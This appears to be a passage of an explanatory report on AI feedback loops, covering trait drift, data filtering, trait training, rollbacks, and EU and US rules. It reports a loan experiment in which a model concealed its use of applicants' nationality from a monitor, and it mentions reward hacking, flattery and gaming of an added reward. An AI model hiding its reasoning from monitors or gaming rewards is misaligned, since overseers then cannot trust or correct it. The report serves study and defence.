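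How far fresh human data can hold back a loop depends on its share of each training set. Suppose a loop adds one percentage point to the gap between the model's use of a phrase and people's use of it, and each retraining then removes a share h of the gap. The gap settles at

(1 − h) ÷ h percentage points

The habit settles at 9 points with 10% fresh text and at 4 points with 20%, so adding more fresh text weakens it but does not eliminate it. Human data is expensive, and it becomes less useful as a reference when people adopt the habits of the models they use.

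Longer intervals between updates give developers more time to notice a problem. In the earlier example of a trait whose odds grow by 5% a round, it reaches 9% of answers in about ten days with five-hour rounds and almost four years with monthly ones. Longer intervals help only if each update stays the same size. A company that updates monthly but trains on a month of feedback each time may change the model just as much as frequent updates would. Longer intervals also delay improvements and, as Cursor found, make training harder.

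### Stopping traits from carrying over

When developers reuse a model's answers as training data, they can filter out those with unwanted traits, as OpenAI did with answers containing creature words. But filters can miss some traits, because in subliminal learning a preference can pass to the newly trained model even when no trace of it is visible in the text. Generating the data with a model built on a different base model reduces that risk but requires an additional model.

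A filter also selects, so developers should check which traits it favours. They can do this before any training if they log the examples it discards. If the filter keeps 80% of the answers that contain a trait and 60% of those that don't, it multiplies the trait's odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.33. A trait in 20% of the original answers will then be in 25% of the training data. Cursor could have used such a log to notice that Composer's broken tool calls were becoming more common, though not to work out what to do about them. Storing discarded data takes space and can create privacy problems, but counts of the main traits may be enough.

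Developers can also keep some evaluations out of both training and routine decisions about which version to release. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues liken training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria. In the loan experiment, a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model almost never triggered it. The researchers detected the hidden use of nationality only when they changed the applicant's nationality and kept the rest of the application the same.

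That experiment does not show that training against the monitor caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, which rewarded mentions of nationality, yet the model still hid the information in its tone. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality. The result is better evidence that a monitor can miss a problem than that training against it creates one.

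A reserved test is useful only if someone eventually acts on the result, but each time a company rejects a version for failing it, the test becomes part of the selection process. Companies therefore need a supply of new tests and a rule about when to use them.

### Training for wanted traits

Developers can add an opposing pressure instead of removing the unwanted one. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested this. The researchers wrote descriptions of 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model invent difficult conversations that test these traits in 12 fields such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer. In one, a user questions a medical study that the assistant cited earlier, and a good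 answer withdraws the claim.

These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement-learning data. A comparison model had the same amount of training, all of it on the standard data. On new conversations of the same kind, the first model scored 0.607 on average and the comparison model scored 0.406.

More importantly, Jagadeesh and colleagues report that the first model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations of problems such as deception and reward hacking, which other researchers had built for other purposes. Across all 53, its scores improved by an average of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant. When the additional conversations were only about health, the model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including one of reward hacking in code.

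Because of this transfer, the method could help with traits that nobody has noticed. If a reward for honesty in medical conversations also discourages flattery in chat, it opposes the pressure from users' ratings even if nobody measures flattery. The method replaces only a twentieth of the data.

The trained model was also harder to push towards harmful behaviour with prompts, though it followed helpful prompts as well as before. After further training on bad medical advice, it held up much better than a comparison model on tests unrelated to health. But the comparison model had not been trained with reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

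No experiment has yet combined this training with a live feedback loop, so it is unclear how long the traits would last under steady pressure from users. Samyani and Jozdien found much weaker effects on some other models. A model can also learn to hack the added reward, for example by sounding modest without being more accurate. Someone also has to choose the traits, and Jagadeesh and colleagues, who describe theirs as a starting point for research, say that the choice of values needs input from society.

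### Rolling back a release

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of users and expands access if nothing goes wrong. This limits the number of people a fault can affect. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a first stage with a million conversations should produce about ten cases. But someone has to look for them, and a stage lasting a few days can't reveal changes in users that take months. OpenAI tried its April 2025 update on a small group first, and those users reacted favourably.

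Rollback replaces a faulty version with an earlier one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. It is the most dependable way to restore a model's behaviour, because the old weights have not changed. But the effects of a loop are often stored outside the weights:

- **Users.** People keep habits and opinions they formed with the faulty version, much as users of X kept the accounts that its algorithm had led them to follow.
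- **Saved notes.** An agent can read notes that the faulty version wrote, and follow them.
- **Published text.** If users posted one in every thousand of a billion daily answers, five days would put five million texts on the web, where later models could learn from them.
- **Models in training.** A successor may already be in training, as GPT-5.5 was when OpenAI found the source of the goblins.

A company can limit this damage by labelling notes, ratings and outputs with the version they came from. After a rollback, it can delete that version's notes and leave its ratings and outputs out of the next training set. The ratings are a risk because users may have rewarded the fault that led to the rollback. The company can't recall text that others have already copied.

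Fixing problems after release also rests on assumptions that may not hold for more capable systems. Farquhar and colleagues list four: someone notices the problem, developers can fix it without breaking something else, they can replace the running system, and all this happens before the problem causes serious harm.

### What EU law requires

Companies bear only part of the harm from these loops, so they may do less about them than the public would want. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is unusual in mentioning feedback loops directly. Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. They must also address any such loops with suitable safeguards. High-risk systems include those for hiring, credit decisions and exam marking, as well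 as safety components of products such as medical devices.

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider (usually the developer) must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the requirements of the EU AI Act. Article 43 requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification". A system that keeps learning might otherwise need one constantly, so Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. Recital 128, in the Act's preamble, describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

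The exception rewards planning, but providers of most listed high-risk systems assess their own compliance without an outside body, so the same provider writes the plan and judges whether it is good enough. The side effects that matter most here are also the hardest to plan for, because a provider can more easily specify how often a hiring tool will retrain than predict which accidental trait it will pick up.

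Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to actively collect and analyse data on how high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime. Where relevant, they must also analyse how these systems interact with other AI systems, which could reveal the hidden feedback loops that Sculley and colleagues described. The Act's preamble gives as one reason for monitoring that some systems continue to learn. Providers must also report serious incidents, such as deaths, major damage or breaches of fundamental rights, but a slow change that harms each person slightly would rarely qualify.

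The Digital Omnibus, an amending law (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), postponed the main requirements, including Article 15. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

High-risk systems on the market before these dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption is a problem for systems that learn, because their behaviour can change a great deal while their design stays the same.

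The Omnibus also makes feedback loops that involve bias easier to study. It lets companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in AI systems outside the high-risk category. It specifically mentions cases in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs.

Responsibility for an AI system can pass to another company that modifies it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European regulation think tank CERRE, explains that a company may become the new provider if its modification results in a high-risk system. The paper calls for clearer rules on when this happens and what each company must then do. The Omnibus requires the original provider to help the new one, for example by sharing documentation and known failures, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

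### How US medical-device rules compare

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, and significant changes normally need another review. Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers include a predetermined change control plan in their application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, a plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

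For instance, the manufacturer of software that detects tumours in scans could plan to retrain it on images from new kinds of scanner. A protocol would set out which data to use, how accurate each new version must be and what happens if it falls short. Both the EU and US rules allow planned changes, but in the US a regulator checks the plan in advance. In the EU, an outside body also examines many medical devices, whereas a hiring tool may be assessed only by its provider.

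A harmful update can still pass a plan's tests if they use data that the system has influenced. For example, software might warn doctors about patients with more than a 20% risk of a dangerous infection. One group has a 30% risk without treatment, but the warnings lead to early treatment that lowers it to 10%. A version retrained on these records predicts 10% and stops warning about the group. It passes an accuracy test because it fits recent records better than the old version. Without the warnings, though, the patients no longer get early treatment, and their risk returns to 30%. The protocol would need to account for treatment or compare patients' outcomes under the two versions.

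### Loops that these rules miss

Article 15(4) fits some loops much better than others, even for high-risk systems.

| Loop | Does Article 15(4) cover it? |
|---|---|
| Updates from live user feedback | Yes, if the system learns automatically and biased outputs affect what it learns from; less clearly if staff train and release each version |
| Context and memory | Possibly, if saving notes counts as continuing to learn |
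| Reuse of outputs as data | Yes, if the outputs return to the same system; probably not if another company trains on them |
| Release decisions | No, though a new version may need a new assessment |
| Users' adaptation | Only where it returns to the system as biased input |
| Market competition | No |

The larger gap is that the Act does not class most systems with well-documented feedback loops as high-risk. General chatbots, coding assistants and social media feeds usually fall outside the category. The Act lists police software that assesses how likely a particular person is to offend, but not software that only chooses where to send patrols, even though patrol software is one of the best-known examples of a feedback loop.

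Other EU rules address part of this problem. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms must do the same for risks from their recommender systems, and must offer a feed that does not rely on profiling users. These duties could lead a company to investigate a feedback loop, but neither set of rules requires it to measure how much users' reactions, reused outputs or release decisions have changed its system.
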